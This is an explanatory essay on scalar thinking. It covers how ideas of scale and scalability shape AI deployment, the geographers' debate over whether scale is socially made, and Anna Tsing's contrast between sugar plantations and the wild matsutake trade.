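# Scalar thinking: how ideas of scale and scalability shape the deployment of AI and other technologies

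## What scale, scalability and scalar thinking mean

Scalar thinking is a term from the social study of technology for the habits of talking and reasoning about scale that make it seem natural for a technology to spread to more users, countries and uses. A company would be thinking this way if, after launching a product in one country, it discussed only when to launch it in the next forty and never whether to. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) applied the term to companies that build artificial intelligence. The paper took the term from anthropologists, who had been asking for some years how people come to treat one thing as big and another as small, or one place as "local" and another as "global".

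The term is hard to follow without some older vocabulary, because "scale" has several meanings and speakers seldom say which one they intend. In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, the legal scholars McKenna and Hartzog (2026) gathered uses of the word from court rulings, law reviews and journalism, and found that hardly anyone defines it. In one ruling, a database fails to scale beyond four processors, and in a law review article, reading privacy notices fails to scale. McKenna and Hartzog also criticize one of themselves for having written that informed consent does not scale without losing its legitimacy, without explaining what "scale" meant.

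### Three senses of scale

In its plainest sense, scale is the amount or number of something, such as users, gigabytes of data or factories. People who agree on what counts as a user will also agree that ten million users is a larger scale than ten thousand.

Scale can also mean a level, such as local, national or global. People tend to picture levels as nested one inside the next, and the anthropologists Carr and Lempert compare them to Russian dolls in *Pragmatics of Scale* (2016). The number of users a system has does not determine its level. For example, a program that suggests the next word as a person types, with 200,000 users in 20 languages, could be a national product in India, whose constitution lists 22 languages, or it could have users on five continents. The distinction matters for reading the research because Madaio and colleagues deal with geographic scale, the spread of systems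 to new places, and set aside both the number of users and the size of training datasets.

The remaining sense is mostly used with the verb. An investor who asks whether a business "scales" wants to know whether it can grow, and a firm with three customers may scale better than one with three million. According to McKenna and Hartzog, people who say that something "won't scale" usually mean that it would be hard to do more of it at an acceptable cost.

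Speakers mix these senses, often within a sentence. "We now have 200,000 users worldwide" uses a count to support a claim about level, and a hopeful listener may also hear a forecast of growth. People persuade partly by mixing the senses, which is roughly why Carr and Lempert decline to sort them into fixed types. Readers still need to tell the senses apart to notice the mixing.

### Scalability and economies of scale

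Scalability is the ability to grow, and the word has a technical history in computing. *Against Scale* (Hanna and Park, 2020) quotes a definition from a paper that Bondi published in 2000. There, scalability "connotes the ability of a system to accommodate an increasing number of elements", to handle growing volumes of work "gracefully", or to be open to enlargement. Bondi joined these abilities with "and/or", and a system can have one without the others. For example, a database may hold ten times as many records as before but take a minute to find any of them. It accommodates more elements, but few people would say it handles the work gracefully.

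Engineers have since become wary of calling a system "scalable" without qualification. Kleppmann and Riccomini (2026) define scalability as a system's ability to cope with increased load in *DDIA 2nd Edition Excerpt*, a chapter from a widely used textbook on data systems. They call it "meaningless to say" that a system is or isn't scalable without specifying how it will grow. Load might mean requests per second or shopping-cart checkouts per hour. Two systems that each take in 100 megabytes a second need quite different designs if one receives 100,000 tiny requests every second and the other receives three huge files a minute.

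Once engineers have described the load on a system, they can ask how performance changes if the load rises and the machinery stays the same, or how much more machinery they would need to keep performance the same. If twice the machinery can handle twice the load at the same performance, the system has linear scalability.

Economists use a related term, economies of scale, for cases where the average cost of a unit falls as output rises. A common reason is a fixed cost, which stays the same however much a firm produces. A newspaper pays its reporters the same wages whether it prints a thousand copies or a million, so the wage cost per copy falls as it prints more.

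Being able to grow and getting cheaper with growth are different things. A cleaning firm that hires a second crew whenever it doubles its clients may grow for years with no economies of scale at all. Nor does software always get cheaper to run. Kleppmann and Riccomini say that a system will occasionally handle twice the load with less than twice the resources, but that costs are much more likely to rise faster than the load does. (They are writing about the running of computer systems. The cost of writing the software in the first place is a fixed cost, and there the newspaper's arithmetic applies.)

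Anthropologists use a stricter definition. Tsing (2012), in *On Nonscalability*, describes scalability as "the ability to expand without distorting the framework". By this definition, something is scalable only if it can grow and stay what it was. That is a demanding standard compared with engineering practice. Kleppmann and Riccomini warn that a design suited to one level of load will probably not cope with ten times as much, and they expect the engineers of a fast-growing service to rethink its design at every tenfold increase. A service that goes from 10,000 users to 10 million has grown tenfold three times. Its servers and databases may have changed completely, while a user would see the same page with the same buttons. Whether its framework has changed depends on which parts a person decides to call the framework, and much of the later argument about scale depends on similar decisions.

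Growth can also change a technology's effects even when the technology stays the same. McKenna and Hartzog separate cases where "scale is more", in which the same effects add up, from cases where "scale is different", in which new kinds of effect appear past some point. Vaccination is their clearest example of the second. Once enough of a population is immune, a disease can no longer spread easily. This herd immunity depends on reaching a threshold, so a population at 80 percent of the threshold does not have 80 percent of the protection. They see a similar change in doorbell cameras with facial recognition. One such camera identifies whoever comes to the door, but a city full of them could nearly end anonymity in the street.

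### An example with twenty languages

Suppose, using invented figures, that the word-suggestion program costs $10 million to build and $1 per user per year to run, and that it serves 20 languages with 10,000 users each, or 200,000 users in total. If the company adapts nothing, each user's share of the building cost is $50, so the first-year cost is $51 per user.

Now suppose each language needs $500,000 of local work before the program is any good in it: collecting text from native speakers, paying people who know the language to test the suggestions, and removing any that are slurs. For twenty languages, this work adds $10 million, or $50 per user, which brings the first-year cost to $101 per user.

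The gap matters more as the company adds languages. With 10,000 users in each, the first-year costs run as follows.

| Languages | Users | Cost per user, no local work | Cost per user, with local work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $1,001 | $1,051 |
| 20 | 200,000 | $51 | $101 |
| 40 | 400,000 | $26 | $76 |
| 200 | 2,000,000 | $6 | $56 |

In the third column, the cost per user falls toward $1, the price of running the program for one more person. In the fourth, it can never fall below $51, because every new language needs its own local work. The kind of growth makes a large difference, consistent with the engineers' warning. If the company stays with 20 languages and finds 100,000 users in each, it also reaches two million users, but the cost with local work is $11 per user instead of $56. By this measure, a language with only 1,000 users is very expensive to serve, because its local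 work costs $500 per user.

Whether the program scales depends on the definition. An economist would find economies of scale in both columns. Even with local work, going from 20 languages to 40 doubles the users and raises the total cost by only about half, from $20.2 million to $30.4 million. By Tsing's definition, the version without local work scales, but it is doubtful that the other version does, because the program has to change for each language it enters. The company might reply that the local work is part of the framework, since it follows the same $500,000 procedure every time. An investor who sees the $51 figure and one who sees the $101 figure are looking at the same program and users, but they differ over whether the local work is a necessary part of the product or an optional extra.

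The arithmetic can't show whether the local work is necessary. The $51 leaves out any harm that bad suggestions do to the people who receive them, since the company doesn't pay for it. But local work isn't always necessary. For a service that stores photographs, spending half a million dollars per language would mostly be waste. And if a company holds back a product until it can pay for the full adaptation, some people who would gladly have used a mediocre version get nothing. Whether the work is necessary depends on the product and the people who use it, so someone has to study both to find out.

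### What it means to call scale constructed

Scholars who write critically about scale often call it socially constructed, meaning that people gave it its present form through decisions, conventions and institutions, and could have made it differently. Time zones, for example, are socially constructed. The sun rises earlier in some places than in others, but governments drew the lines between the zones and occasionally move them.

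Carr and Lempert use an example from *Moby-Dick* to argue that scales are "not given but made". The narrator, Ishmael, wants readers who have never been to sea to grasp the size of a sperm whale. He estimates that it weighs at least ninety tons and, counting thirteen men to the ton, concludes that it outweighs a village of 1,100 people. Ishmael chose a comparison that makes the whale seem enormous, when it would seem tiny compared with the ocean. The whale's weight is the same either way, and Carr and Lempert add that there are still "actual skeletons of sperm whales on beaches".

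Scale is constructed in the sense that people choose what to count, where one unit ends and the next begins, and what to treat as staying the same. Once they have made those choices, how many users a product has is still a matter of fact.

These choices can change the figures. Suppose that four of the program's 20 languages are Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian, which many linguists regard as varieties of a single language. If the company treats them as one language and adapts the program only once, it saves $1.5 million, and the cost per user drops from $101 to $93.50 even though the number of users stays the same. People, including native speakers, could disagree about whether this is a sensible economy or a slight to three of the four groups.

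Carr and Lempert go further and write that "there are no ideologically neutral scales". This claim is easier to defend for some senses of scale than for others. Once "user" is defined, a count of users is right or wrong regardless of whose interests it serves. But the decision to report how many users a product has, rather than, say, how many languages it works well in, is much harder to call neutral.

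### Scalar thinking

A discourse, as social scientists use the word, is a shared way of talking and reasoning about a subject, established enough that the people who share it take certain things for granted. It is broader than a slogan and need not be dishonest. Managers who speak of "untapped markets" may sincerely believe in them, but the phrase implies that the product will eventually reach those markets.

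Madaio and colleagues use scalar thinking to mean the "discourses of scale that motivate and enable AI systems" to spread "across contexts and over time". They argue that scale is "not simply an objective property" of a system, such as its number of users or locations, because those counts depend on earlier choices. Their example is the word "context", which might refer to countries, regions or market tiers, a company's ranking of places by their value to the business. A company that plans by tier will list different places to expand to next, and different things to learn before it does, than one that plans by language.

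The definition includes a causal claim. If a discourse motivates and enables the spread of a system, then the system would have spread less, or differently, had people talked and reasoned in some other way. That may be true, but a definition can't show it. Companies also expand because expansion is profitable, and their talk of scale could simply describe decisions they would have made anyway. Finding out whether the discourse had an effect requires evidence about particular decisions.

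Scalar thinking is easy to confuse with two related terms. Scale thinking is Hanna and Park's name for an outlook, common in Silicon Valley, that puts scalability ahead of other aims and treats it as morally good. A person can engage in scalar thinking without sharing that outlook. *The politics of scaling* (Pfotenhauer, Laurent and colleagues, 2021) uses its title phrase to describe how the pursuit of scalability shifts power from some people to others and narrows the range of problems and solutions that anyone considers.

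## How scale came to be seen as socially made, 1980s to 2016

The idea that people make scale came largely from geographers, who began to argue for it in the early 1980s and were still debating it twenty-five years later. They thought mostly about levels, such as the city, the nation and the globe, and much less about counts.

The older view of scale treats levels as a way to sort facts. In *Flat ontology and the deconstruction of scale* (2006), the geographer Chris Collinge dates the framework of nested levels to the 1950s and 1960s, when geographers used it to describe patterns at different degrees of aggregation. They might map unemployment by neighbourhood, then combine the neighbourhoods into cities and the cities into nations. Geographers knew that governments had drawn the boundaries, but the levels themselves seemed to need no more explanation than the magnifications on a microscope.

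### Levels as products of struggle

Marston, Jones and Woodward (2005), in *Human geography without scale*, treat a 1982 paper by Peter Taylor as the start of the view that scale is socially made. Taylor worked from world-systems theory, which holds that capitalism is a single worldwide economy. In his account, people experience that economy in their city, the nation is the level of ideology, and the world economy is the "scale of reality", where the causes lie. For example, when a shipyard closes, a welder loses her job in one town and hears politicians debate the closure as a national failure, but by Taylor's account the cause is a change in the world market for ships. Taylor also traced the three levels to the growth of capitalism, which meant that they had a history.

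Neil Smith, in *Uneven Development* (1984), and later essays, tried to explain why capitalism would produce levels at all. As Marston and colleagues summarize him, a level is a temporary settlement between competition and cooperation. Employers in a city compete for workers, for example, but they all need roads, schools and courts, and they have to share these within some boundary. Smith also named two things people do when a settlement doesn't suit them. They "jump" scales when they extend a claim from one level to another, as tenants might who win a rent freeze from their city and then campaign for a national one. They "bend" scales when they challenge assumptions about which activities belong at which level, as a mayor might by negotiating with foreign governments. Geographers came to call such conflicts the politics of scale. (The similar phrase "politics of scaling", from Pfotenhauer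 and colleagues, is about the pursuit of growth.)

Neil Brenner added that one can understand a level only through its links to the others, and that each round of investment relies on a fairly fixed arrangement of levels. Erik Swyngedouw studied how such arrangements shift, and in 2000 he described one such shift in European integration. Before monetary union, a national government could both manage its currency and tax its richer regions to support its poorer ones. Union moved part of economic management to the European level but left redistribution to national governments, which were cutting it back. Cities and regions then competed harder with one another, and people in those that lost could expect less help than before. Swyngedouw concluded that the change had trapped a growing part of Europe's population in unemployment, poverty and reduced rights of citizenship.

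Andrew Jonas, who quotes this account in *Pro scale* (2006) and broadly agrees with Swyngedouw, concedes that a critic could accuse it of generalizing too much and neglecting causes. That criticism seems fair, because unemployment in Europe had several causes, and one would want to compare regions inside the monetary union with similar regions outside it before blaming the shift of powers. It is hard to dispute the more modest claim that governments moved some powers to a higher level, left others where they were, and could have decided otherwise.

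The idea also gave geographers a reason why their field should matter to the other social sciences. If social processes produce the levels at which people live, then nobody can fully explain a society without explaining its geography. According to the encyclopedia entry *Scale and Anti Scale* (2017), this argument helped draw many human geographers to theories of scale.

### The missing household

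In *The social construction of scale*, Marston (2000) reviewed this work and objected that it contained little serious discussion of consumption or of social reproduction, meaning the cooking, child-rearing and care that keep people alive and fit to work. The existing accounts explained how employers and governments had made the city into a level, but they largely left out households, which buy much of what factories make and raise the people who work in them. Marston also wanted theories of scale to address systems of domination besides capitalism.

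Brenner replied that Marston had confused a scale with a place, and that the home was a place. In *States, scales and households*, Marston and Smith (2001) credited him with "a host of excellent points" but disputed his criticism. Smith had already added the home and the human body to his list of scales. By 2005 Brenner accepted the body as a scale, but still not the home.

It is hard to think of a fact that would settle whether a home is a level of scale. A household has members, rules and a boundary, and it sits inside a city as a city sits inside a nation. If that is enough, Marston was right to count the home as a level, but a school or a prison would also qualify, and the list has no obvious end. If it isn't enough, someone needs to say what else a level requires.

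### The proposal to do without scale

Five years after her review, Marston proposed with Jones and Woodward that human geographers drop the concept of scale. They had collected their colleagues' definitions of it and found that these differed widely. Brenner described scale as a scaffolding of territories from the globe down to the body, while Nigel Thrift had written in 1995 that "There is no such thing as a scale".

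Marston and colleagues begin with the confusion between size and level. They argue that people who call an event national could just as well say that it extends over a large area. Speaking of a level adds only the impression of looking up at it. The geographer Gerry Kearns objected, in a comment that they print, that laws and organizations do nest places inside one another. What happens in parliament sets conditions for what can happen in a neighbourhood, whether or not anyone approves, and parliament depends on neighbourhoods in turn because people vote in them. Marston and colleagues replied that nobody encounters the nation "up there". People encounter borders, documents, rules and the officials who enforce them, all of which are in particular places.

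Marston and colleagues also argue that the contrast between "local" and "global" brings other contrasts with it. Writers tend to describe whatever is global as causal, dynamic and economic, and whatever is local as concrete, static and cultural, so local life becomes a case study of forces from elsewhere. Their best example is outsourcing. A worker who loses her job is told that the global economy is responsible, even though managers in a boardroom decided to dismiss her and signed the notice. The managers can blame globalization too. Marston and colleagues don't deny that the boardroom's decision depends on events in many other places, but they object that calling the cause "global" gives it no specific location and leaves the worker with nobody to argue with.

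Two further objections concern research. A researcher who starts with the neighbourhood, the city, the nation and the globe as levels will find something to assign to each, and may overlook whatever doesn't fit. And anyone who writes from the global level appears to observe from no particular position, which makes it easy to forget that the writer has one.

They propose replacing levels with a "flat ontology", an ontology being an account of what kinds of things exist. Theirs contains sites, which are settings that bring together people, objects, habits and rules, and that connect to other sites. A boardroom and a kitchen are both sites. They distinguish this from the idea, popular at the time, of a world in which money and people flow unobstructed. They point out that an account containing only flows would have trouble explaining the wall that Israel was then building between itself and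 the Palestinians.

### The replies

Scott William Hoefle, an anthropologist who had worked with geographers for decades, answered with two cases from the Brazilian Amazon in *Eliminating scale and killing the goose that laid the golden egg?* (2006). In the 1980s, fishers in the municipality of Silves organized against commercial boats entering their waters. They formed a municipal association with help from Catholic clergy and laypeople, and it pressed the local government, and later the state and federal governments, to protect their fishing grounds. They succeeded, and became well known around the time of the 1992 UN conference in Rio de Janeiro. Foreign governments and international charities then gave the movement millions of dollars directly, and it split. One half became a make-work project that struggled once the money ran low. The other half went into debt on farming schemes that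 failed when crops caught disease and prices fell.

Hoefle contrasts Silves with COIAB, a consortium that Indigenous groups of the Brazilian Amazon founded in 1989. By 2006 it had 56 member organizations representing more than 200,000 individuals from 163 peoples, and allies at every level from the village to the international conference. It had won enormous reservations and funding for health programmes. Hoefle concludes that movements in the Amazon succeed when they work through all the levels, and that a theory without levels can't explain their success.

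The comparison is suggestive, but two cases can't establish much. Crop disease and falling prices might have ruined the Silves farmers even if they had consulted more levels of government, and a sudden gift of millions can split an organization anywhere. Marston and colleagues could also describe COIAB's success without mentioning levels, as the work of people who attended particular hearings and knew particular officials. But they would still have to mention that a federal committee, unlike a village meeting, can create a reservation.

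Jonas's own example is the desegregation of American schools. He found that the struggle changed depending on whether the people involved framed it as a matter for the neighbourhood, the suburbs, the central city, the metropolitan area or the federal government. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city's school district has 100,000 pupils, 70 percent of them Black, and that the surrounding suburban districts have 200,000 pupils, 5 percent of them Black. The city could give each of its schools the same mix of pupils and correctly report that its schools are no longer segregated from one another. About 27 percent of pupils in the whole metropolitan area are Black, yet seven in eight of the Black pupils would still attend a school that is 70 percent Black. A campaigner would therefore judge desegregation complete when comparing schools within the district, but barely started when comparing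 them across the metropolitan area.

However, choosing the metropolitan level doesn't give anyone the power to act there. Jonas notes that suburban districts, neighbourhoods and parents resisted metropolitan plans. He warns against concluding that the level at which something important happens is what determines it.

In *Situating Flatness*, Jones, Woodward and Marston (2007) answered their critics and conceded little. A prominent theorist, whom they don't name, had responded early on by in effect agreeing completely and then reminding them that scale exists. They thought Jonas did something similar when he wrote that people who work with scale regard neat levels only as "heuristic abstractions", or tools for thinking, but then insisted that social life necessarily has a scalar side. Helga Leitner and Byron Miller had disagreed more directly, arguing that spaces really do nest and that the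 nesting gives people in different positions different powers and constraints. Jones and colleagues replied that this nesting consists of practices, such as deciding whom to regulate and who may exercise authority, and that one can study the practices without adding a level to contain them.

By this point the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither believed in fixed levels, and both thought that some people's decisions bind far more people than others' do. A geographer can describe a country's government well without using the word "level", but not without explaining who can overrule whom, and that explanation keeps most of what Leitner and Miller wanted to keep. The proposal is useful because it removes the habit of treating "the global" as a cause.

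### Scale as something people use

Marston and colleagues had said scholars could keep levels, combine them with networks, or abandon them. Collinge pointed out a fourth option, which was to stop using scale to explain other things and start explaining scale itself. He drew on actor-network theory, an approach from the sociology of science that traces how people and objects become linked, and how some of them come to count as big through those links. Postal workers, for example, sort letters by country, town and street. Civil servants update lists of postcodes as buildings go up and come down, and street signs mark where one place ends and another begins. This work places an address inside a town and a town inside a country. A bank's organizational chart produces another set of levels, which needn't match those of the post office.

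Others reached similar positions. Katherine Jones had suggested in 1998 that scale is a way of knowing the world, and that people in political disputes present their side as local or global to improve its standing. In *Rethinking scale as a geographical category*, Moore (2008) proposed that scholars study scale as a practice instead of using it as an analytical tool. In *Reconstructing scale*, MacKinnon argued that people often fight over particular processes and practices that operate at different levels, rather than over scale itself. This fits the school case well, since parents who opposed a metropolitan plan presumably cared about where their children went to school, not about the metropolitan level as such.

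The middle position requires less of a scholar than either of the others. Someone who takes it can study how officials use the word "national", and what happens as a result, without deciding whether the national level exists.

### Carr and Lempert on scale-making

Carr and Lempert took this approach further in *Scale* (2016), a volume of nine case studies. They treat scale as a process first and a product second, and they focus particularly on language because people do much of their measuring and ranking by talking. The cases share four questions: what people compare, what measure they use, whose viewpoint they take, and how the result comes to be taken for granted.

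A chapter by Barbra Meek on the Kaska language, in Canada's Yukon Territory, bears on all four. Officials there compare Indigenous languages with one another and with the territory's other languages, mainly by the number and competence of speakers. They take the viewpoint of an administration with money to allocate. They rely on experts to do the counting and expect them not to meddle. Carr and Lempert observe that people find the figures persuasive partly because they don't see the labour behind them. That labour includes deciding how well a person must speak Kaska to count as a speaker.

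Susan Philips's study of the courts of Tonga deals most closely with the last question. Tongans, like people in many countries, speak of higher and lower courts and seldom ask what makes one court higher than another. Philips finds that the ranking rests on several differences at once. The higher courts have jurisdiction over a wider area, hold legal and administrative authority over the lower ones, hear more serious cases, and have larger and more elaborate courthouses. The courts also differ in which language people speak in them, and when.

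These differences are of separate kinds. Jurisdictions differ in area, courts in their authority over one another, courthouses in physical size, and offences in seriousness, which is a moral judgement. These differences need not line up. A country could hold murder trials in small, plain buildings and hear parking disputes in grand ones. Because they do line up in Tonga, each seems to confirm the others. A visitor who sees an imposing courthouse expects it to hear grave cases, and a person on trial there has reason to think the offence grave. Carr and Lempert call this mutual support "interscalability" and compare it to scaffolding, which people rely on without much noticing it.

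They add that people can take scaffolding apart far more easily than they put it up, but this comparison may mislead, because some differences between the courts matter more than others. If the government moved a higher court into a plain building, its judges could still overrule the lower courts, and the lower courts would probably still obey. If the court kept its grand building but lost the power to overrule, it would soon be higher in name only. Legal authority seems to matter most, and the buildings and the language help people to accept it. Nobody has tested this in Tonga, so how much the other differences contribute is unknown.

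In a second case, people resisted a ranking. Bóly, a largely German-speaking town in Hungary, is administratively subordinate to the nearby county seat, Pécs. In a kitchen conversation that Susan Gal analyses, people from Bóly set this ranking aside and drew on an old local contrast between farmers, who are plain and rooted, and artisans, who are elaborate and worldly. Neither group ranks above the other, so the speakers could describe the two towns as partners by treating them as farmer and artisan. This may well have changed how they felt about Pécs, but it did not change the county's powers.

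Scale-making can also fail. William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for US president in 1896, toured the country by train and shortened his speeches to fit in more stops. He told crowds where he had been and where he was going next, so that a few hundred people at a station could imagine themselves as part of a mass audience. Richard Bauman's chapter presents this as a pioneering effort to assemble a voting public. Bryan lost that election and lost again in 1908, when he used phonograph recordings in his campaign.

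Together, the cases show in some detail how people build scale out of comparisons. They are much weaker evidence of how much doing so changes what happens afterwards. A close reading of Bryan's speeches can't show whether he would have lost by more or by less without his train.

### What follows if people make scale

A figure, such as a count of users, can be accurate even though people chose what to measure. In the invented school example, both campaigners have accurate figures, but the figures measure different things, and one may be the wrong measure for a given purpose.

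An invented scale can still be useful, and it need not be oppressive. The postal workers Collinge describes maintain an entirely artificial hierarchy of places, and they use it to deliver letters.

The geographers' cases suggest that constructed scales are often hard to change, although people sometimes take "constructed" to mean "easy to change". Metropolitan plans for schools ran into districts that already had boundaries, parents and legal powers. European monetary union was the result of a decision, but no member can leave it just by thinking of it differently. Once people have built careers, laws and budgets around a level, those who would lose from a change have reason to resist it.

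If a scale is socially made, someone chose it, or keeps choosing it, and one can ask for the reasons. When a manager attributes a dismissal to the state of the global economy, or a company describes its product as global, it makes sense to ask who decided what, and in which office. The reasons may be good. Showing that an arrangement has alternatives doesn't show that any of them is better, and the literature on scale-making helps less with judging the alternatives than with showing that they exist.

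Carr and Lempert come closest to a standard for judging in their reply to Anna Tsing, who had warned about the ruins scalability leaves behind. They doubt that anything is beyond scaling, and suggest worrying instead about how much control people have over how others scale them. Carr's earlier research on social services in the American Midwest gives an example. Clients complained as a group that their services were inadequate. Administrators borrowed terms such as "denial" and "codependency" from the programme's therapists to recast the group's complaint as symptoms of individuals who each needed treatment. This let the administrators carry on as before and avoid checking whether the services were in fact inadequate.

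## Anna Tsing on growth without change, 2012 to 2015

The warning that Carr and Lempert were answering comes from the anthropologist Anna Tsing's 2012 essay *On Nonscalability*. She condensed the essay into a chapter of *The Mushroom at the End of the World* (2015), her book about the matsutake, a wild mushroom that people pick in forests across the northern hemisphere and sell to Japan. While the geographers had mostly asked where levels such as the city and the nation come from, Tsing asked how a project grows and why so many people came to believe that a good project is one that can grow without changing.

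### Growth that leaves a project as it was

Few things that grow are scalable in Tsing's sense, which requires expanding without distorting their framework. In the essay, which Tsing (2019) republished in a Portuguese collection, she uses her own circle of colleagues as an example. If she adds scholars from another country or discipline, she learns from them and her work changes, so the circle has grown without being scalable. She finds the same pattern in the Javanese markets that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz studied in the mid-twentieth century. The traders' businesses consisted of relationships with particular buyers and other traders, and each new relationship altered the business. Geertz concluded that such markets could not develop, which Tsing thinks reflects the period's idea of progress as much as it reflects Java.

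Tsing argues that relationships change whoever enters them, so anyone who wants a project to grow without changing must keep its parts from forming relationships that might alter it. She compares these parts to pixels. A computer can enlarge a digital photograph smoothly because its pixels are uniform and stay separate from one another. Tsing coined the word "nonsoel", from "nonsocial landscape element", for a plant, a worker or a plot of land that people treat this way.

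The method has a drawback, which Tsing illustrates with research. Economists who survey household income can add thousands of households without redesigning the survey. But if an interviewer finds a district where people don't pool their income by household, the findings won't fit the form, and the economists must either discard them or start again with a different survey. If they discard them, the survey keeps growing and they never learn that its basic unit was wrong for that district.

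Tsing writes that "scalability is not an ordinary feature of nature" and that it takes a lot of work. Her main example of that work is the sugar plantation.

### The plantation, step by step

Portuguese planters grew sugarcane in Brazil in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and Tsing thinks they stumbled on their method. They first killed or drove out the people living on the land and cleared its plants. With no inhabitants left to claim the land, planters could lay out each field much like the next. The habit of rebuilding the land came from Madeira, an Atlantic island where the Portuguese had grown cane earlier. Tsing explains that Madeira was so dry that planters needed irrigation channels. They made prisoners hang from cliffs to dig them, and many died. Brazil had plenty of flat, wet land and didn't need such channels, but planters there still shaped the land into uniform modules.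 Irrigation also let them grow cane so that a whole field was ready at once.

The cane itself was unusually uniform. Growers plant pieces of stalk, which sprout into clones of the original plant. Farmers in New Guinea and Southeast Asia had long produced new varieties by choosing useful hybrids, but Europeans didn't know how to do this, so their cane was uniform more out of ignorance than by design. In the Americas, cane also had no history with local diseases or companion species, so fewer things made it grow differently from place to place.

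Spanish planters in the Caribbean at first relied on Native Americans, who planted the cane in mounds, as they did their own crops. The results were ordinary, and the Spanish switched to the Portuguese method, which used people enslaved in Africa. From the planters' point of view, Tsing writes, these workers had the advantage that they knew nobody nearby and had no established escape routes. A planter could replace one of them with another without dealing with a family or a village.

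The mill then set the pace for everyone, because cut cane soon begins to ferment and lose its sugar. In the Puerto Rican fields that the anthropologist Sidney Mintz studied around 1950, workers had 24 hours to cut the cane and get it to the factory. On the Brazilian plantations, too, people had to cut as fast as they could, and with full attention to avoid injury. This left little room for individual judgement or skill, so to the planter one person's hour of cutting was worth about as much as another's. The historian Vincent Brown describes a Jamaican planter, Simon Taylor, who noted that his mill had run for nearly nine months without a break and that the workers had been getting no more than six hours of rest in 24. Taylor hoped to hire other owners' slaves for the next planting, because he thought the estate could not keep up the pace without killing people.

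Finally, Tsing argues that planters made profits because they could leave extermination and slavery out of their accounts. A planter's costs included the price of a captive, but not the harm that capture did to the captive and the family left behind. Most Europeans who profited lived too far away to see any of this.

English, French and Dutch planters also copied the method in the Caribbean. After the abolition of the slave trade cut into their profits, growers took it to the Pacific, where Asian workers replaced Africans. Citing Mintz, Tsing argues that factory owners copied it too, building the plantation's separation of workers from their surroundings into their own plans. By then, the enclosure of common land had pushed peasants into the cities, cutting them off from their old livelihoods. She connects this with Karl Marx's concept of labour power, the capacity to work under standard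 conditions, which a factory owner can buy from one person as easily as from another.

### The mushroom that nobody could farm

Tsing chose the matsutake as the plantation's opposite. The mushroom is the fruit of an underground fungus that lives among the roots of certain trees. The fungus takes carbohydrates from the tree and in return helps it find nutrients in poor soil. Because neither partner does well alone, nobody can plant the fungus in rows by itself. When Tsing was writing in 2015, Japanese research institutions had spent millions of yen trying to cultivate it without success.

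Oregon's trade in wild mushrooms depends on what industry left behind, though picking them may look like a practice from before industry. In the 1960s and 1970s, foresters in the Pacific Northwest tried to run forests as plantations, planting trees of a single species and age and spacing them for machines. They sprayed everything else with poison and put out every fire. This worked badly in the eastern Cascades, where Native Americans had helped to maintain stands of huge ponderosa pines by burning the undergrowth. After loggers cut the ponderosas, fir and lodgepole pine grew instead. Timber prices fell when Japan found cheaper wood in Southeast Asia, and the companies left.

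The lodgepoles remained, and many grew old because there had been no fires. Tsing reports that matsutake fruit especially well under mature lodgepoles, after forty or fifty years. In the 1990s, US Forest Service researchers found that the region's mushrooms were worth at least as much each year as its timber.

Many of the pickers were refugees from Laos and Cambodia, and some others had lost work in the timber industry. They came for reasons of their own, often including what they called freedom. They had no employer, so a company could not have doubled the harvest by hiring twice as many of them on the same terms. In the evening they sold their mushrooms by the roadside to independent buyers, who sold them on to bulk dealers and exporters. By the next morning the mushrooms were in the hold of an aircraft, sorted by maturity, size and weight. Tsing observes that they had then become scalable.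 An exporter could add one crate to another without knowing anything about the forest or the picker.

### Work that the accounts leave out

Tsing's most general claim, which she draws from cases like this, is that scalable projects depend on unacknowledged nonscalable work and relationships. The claim applies even to the cane fields, where sugarcane benefits from fungi that live inside the plant and help it take up nutrients. European growers didn't know this until recently and believed they were raising a single species.

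Tsing cites Jane Collins's finding that garment factories in Mexico expect new workers to know how to sew already, because they are women. The women learned at home, so the factories don't have to pay to train them. Tsing calls this salvage, meaning that a company profits from something valuable that it did not produce or control. Her largest example is Walmart, which pioneered requiring suppliers to put barcodes on their products. The barcode lets Walmart count and track a shirt in the same way wherever it comes from, without knowing how it was made. The company can therefore expand its shops and inventory smoothly while its suppliers work in thousands of different ways, some of them brutal.

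The claim is too broad. Every human activity depends on something that nobody pays for, even if only sunlight, and a fungus inside a cane stalk raises no question of fairness. Dependence on unpaid work matters more when the project would fail, or cost much more, if it had to pay for that work. A researcher could check this for the garment factory by finding out how long a beginner takes to learn to sew and what she would earn while learning. Tsing doesn't make this calculation, and her examples show that the dependence exists but not how large it is.

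Tsing writes that nonscalable things need not be good and that "it would be a huge mistake to assume that scalability is bad". Unregulated loggers, for example, destroy forests faster than scientific foresters do. Nonscalable things include both love and feudal labour. When Japanese trading companies wanted cheap timber from Southeast Asia, they made deals with corrupt officials and generals, who stripped Indigenous villagers' forests. The logging was not scalable because nobody replanted, but the logs became scalable once the traders had sorted them by size and quality. The mushroom pickers had freedom but no wages or benefits, and in some years there were no mushrooms.

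The economic historian Adam Tooze, in *In the middle of things (sic)*, emphasizes this warning and notes that Tsing does not romanticize the pickers. But she also writes of "ruins" and calls precision's hold over ideas about scale malevolent, so a reader could easily conclude that scalability is bad in itself. By her own account, knowing that a project is scalable isn't enough to tell whether it does harm, and one still has to find out what happens to the people in it.

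### How much one crop can show

Tsing describes cane and matsutake as opposite ends of a spectrum. Extreme cases are good for explaining an idea, but they can't show how most projects grow.

The plantation combined cloned plants with enslaved workers, but farmers can grow cloned plants without enslaving anyone, so the plantation does not show that scalability requires violence. Apple growers also clone their trees, by grafting, and a family can run an orchard of identical trees without coercing anyone. Peasants in India and China grew sugarcane on small plots for centuries. The plantation was one way to produce a great deal of sugar, and planters chose it partly because they could make other people bear its burdens.

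*Tracing out scalable landscapes* later applied Tsing's theory to soybeans, whose global output rose from 27 million tons in 1960 to more than 400 million in 2023. In Brazil, machines plant and harvest soy in long parallel lines, and the crop is shipped out by rail and through ports. This clearly resembles Tsing's account, particularly where soy farms displace the people already on the land. But soy, unlike sugarcane, is grown from seed, and breeders had to develop new varieties before it would do well in tropical Brazil. The farms also need few workers, so interchangeable labour matters much less than it did on a sugar estate. Some of the plantation's features were therefore specific to sugar and slavery, though others have spread widely.

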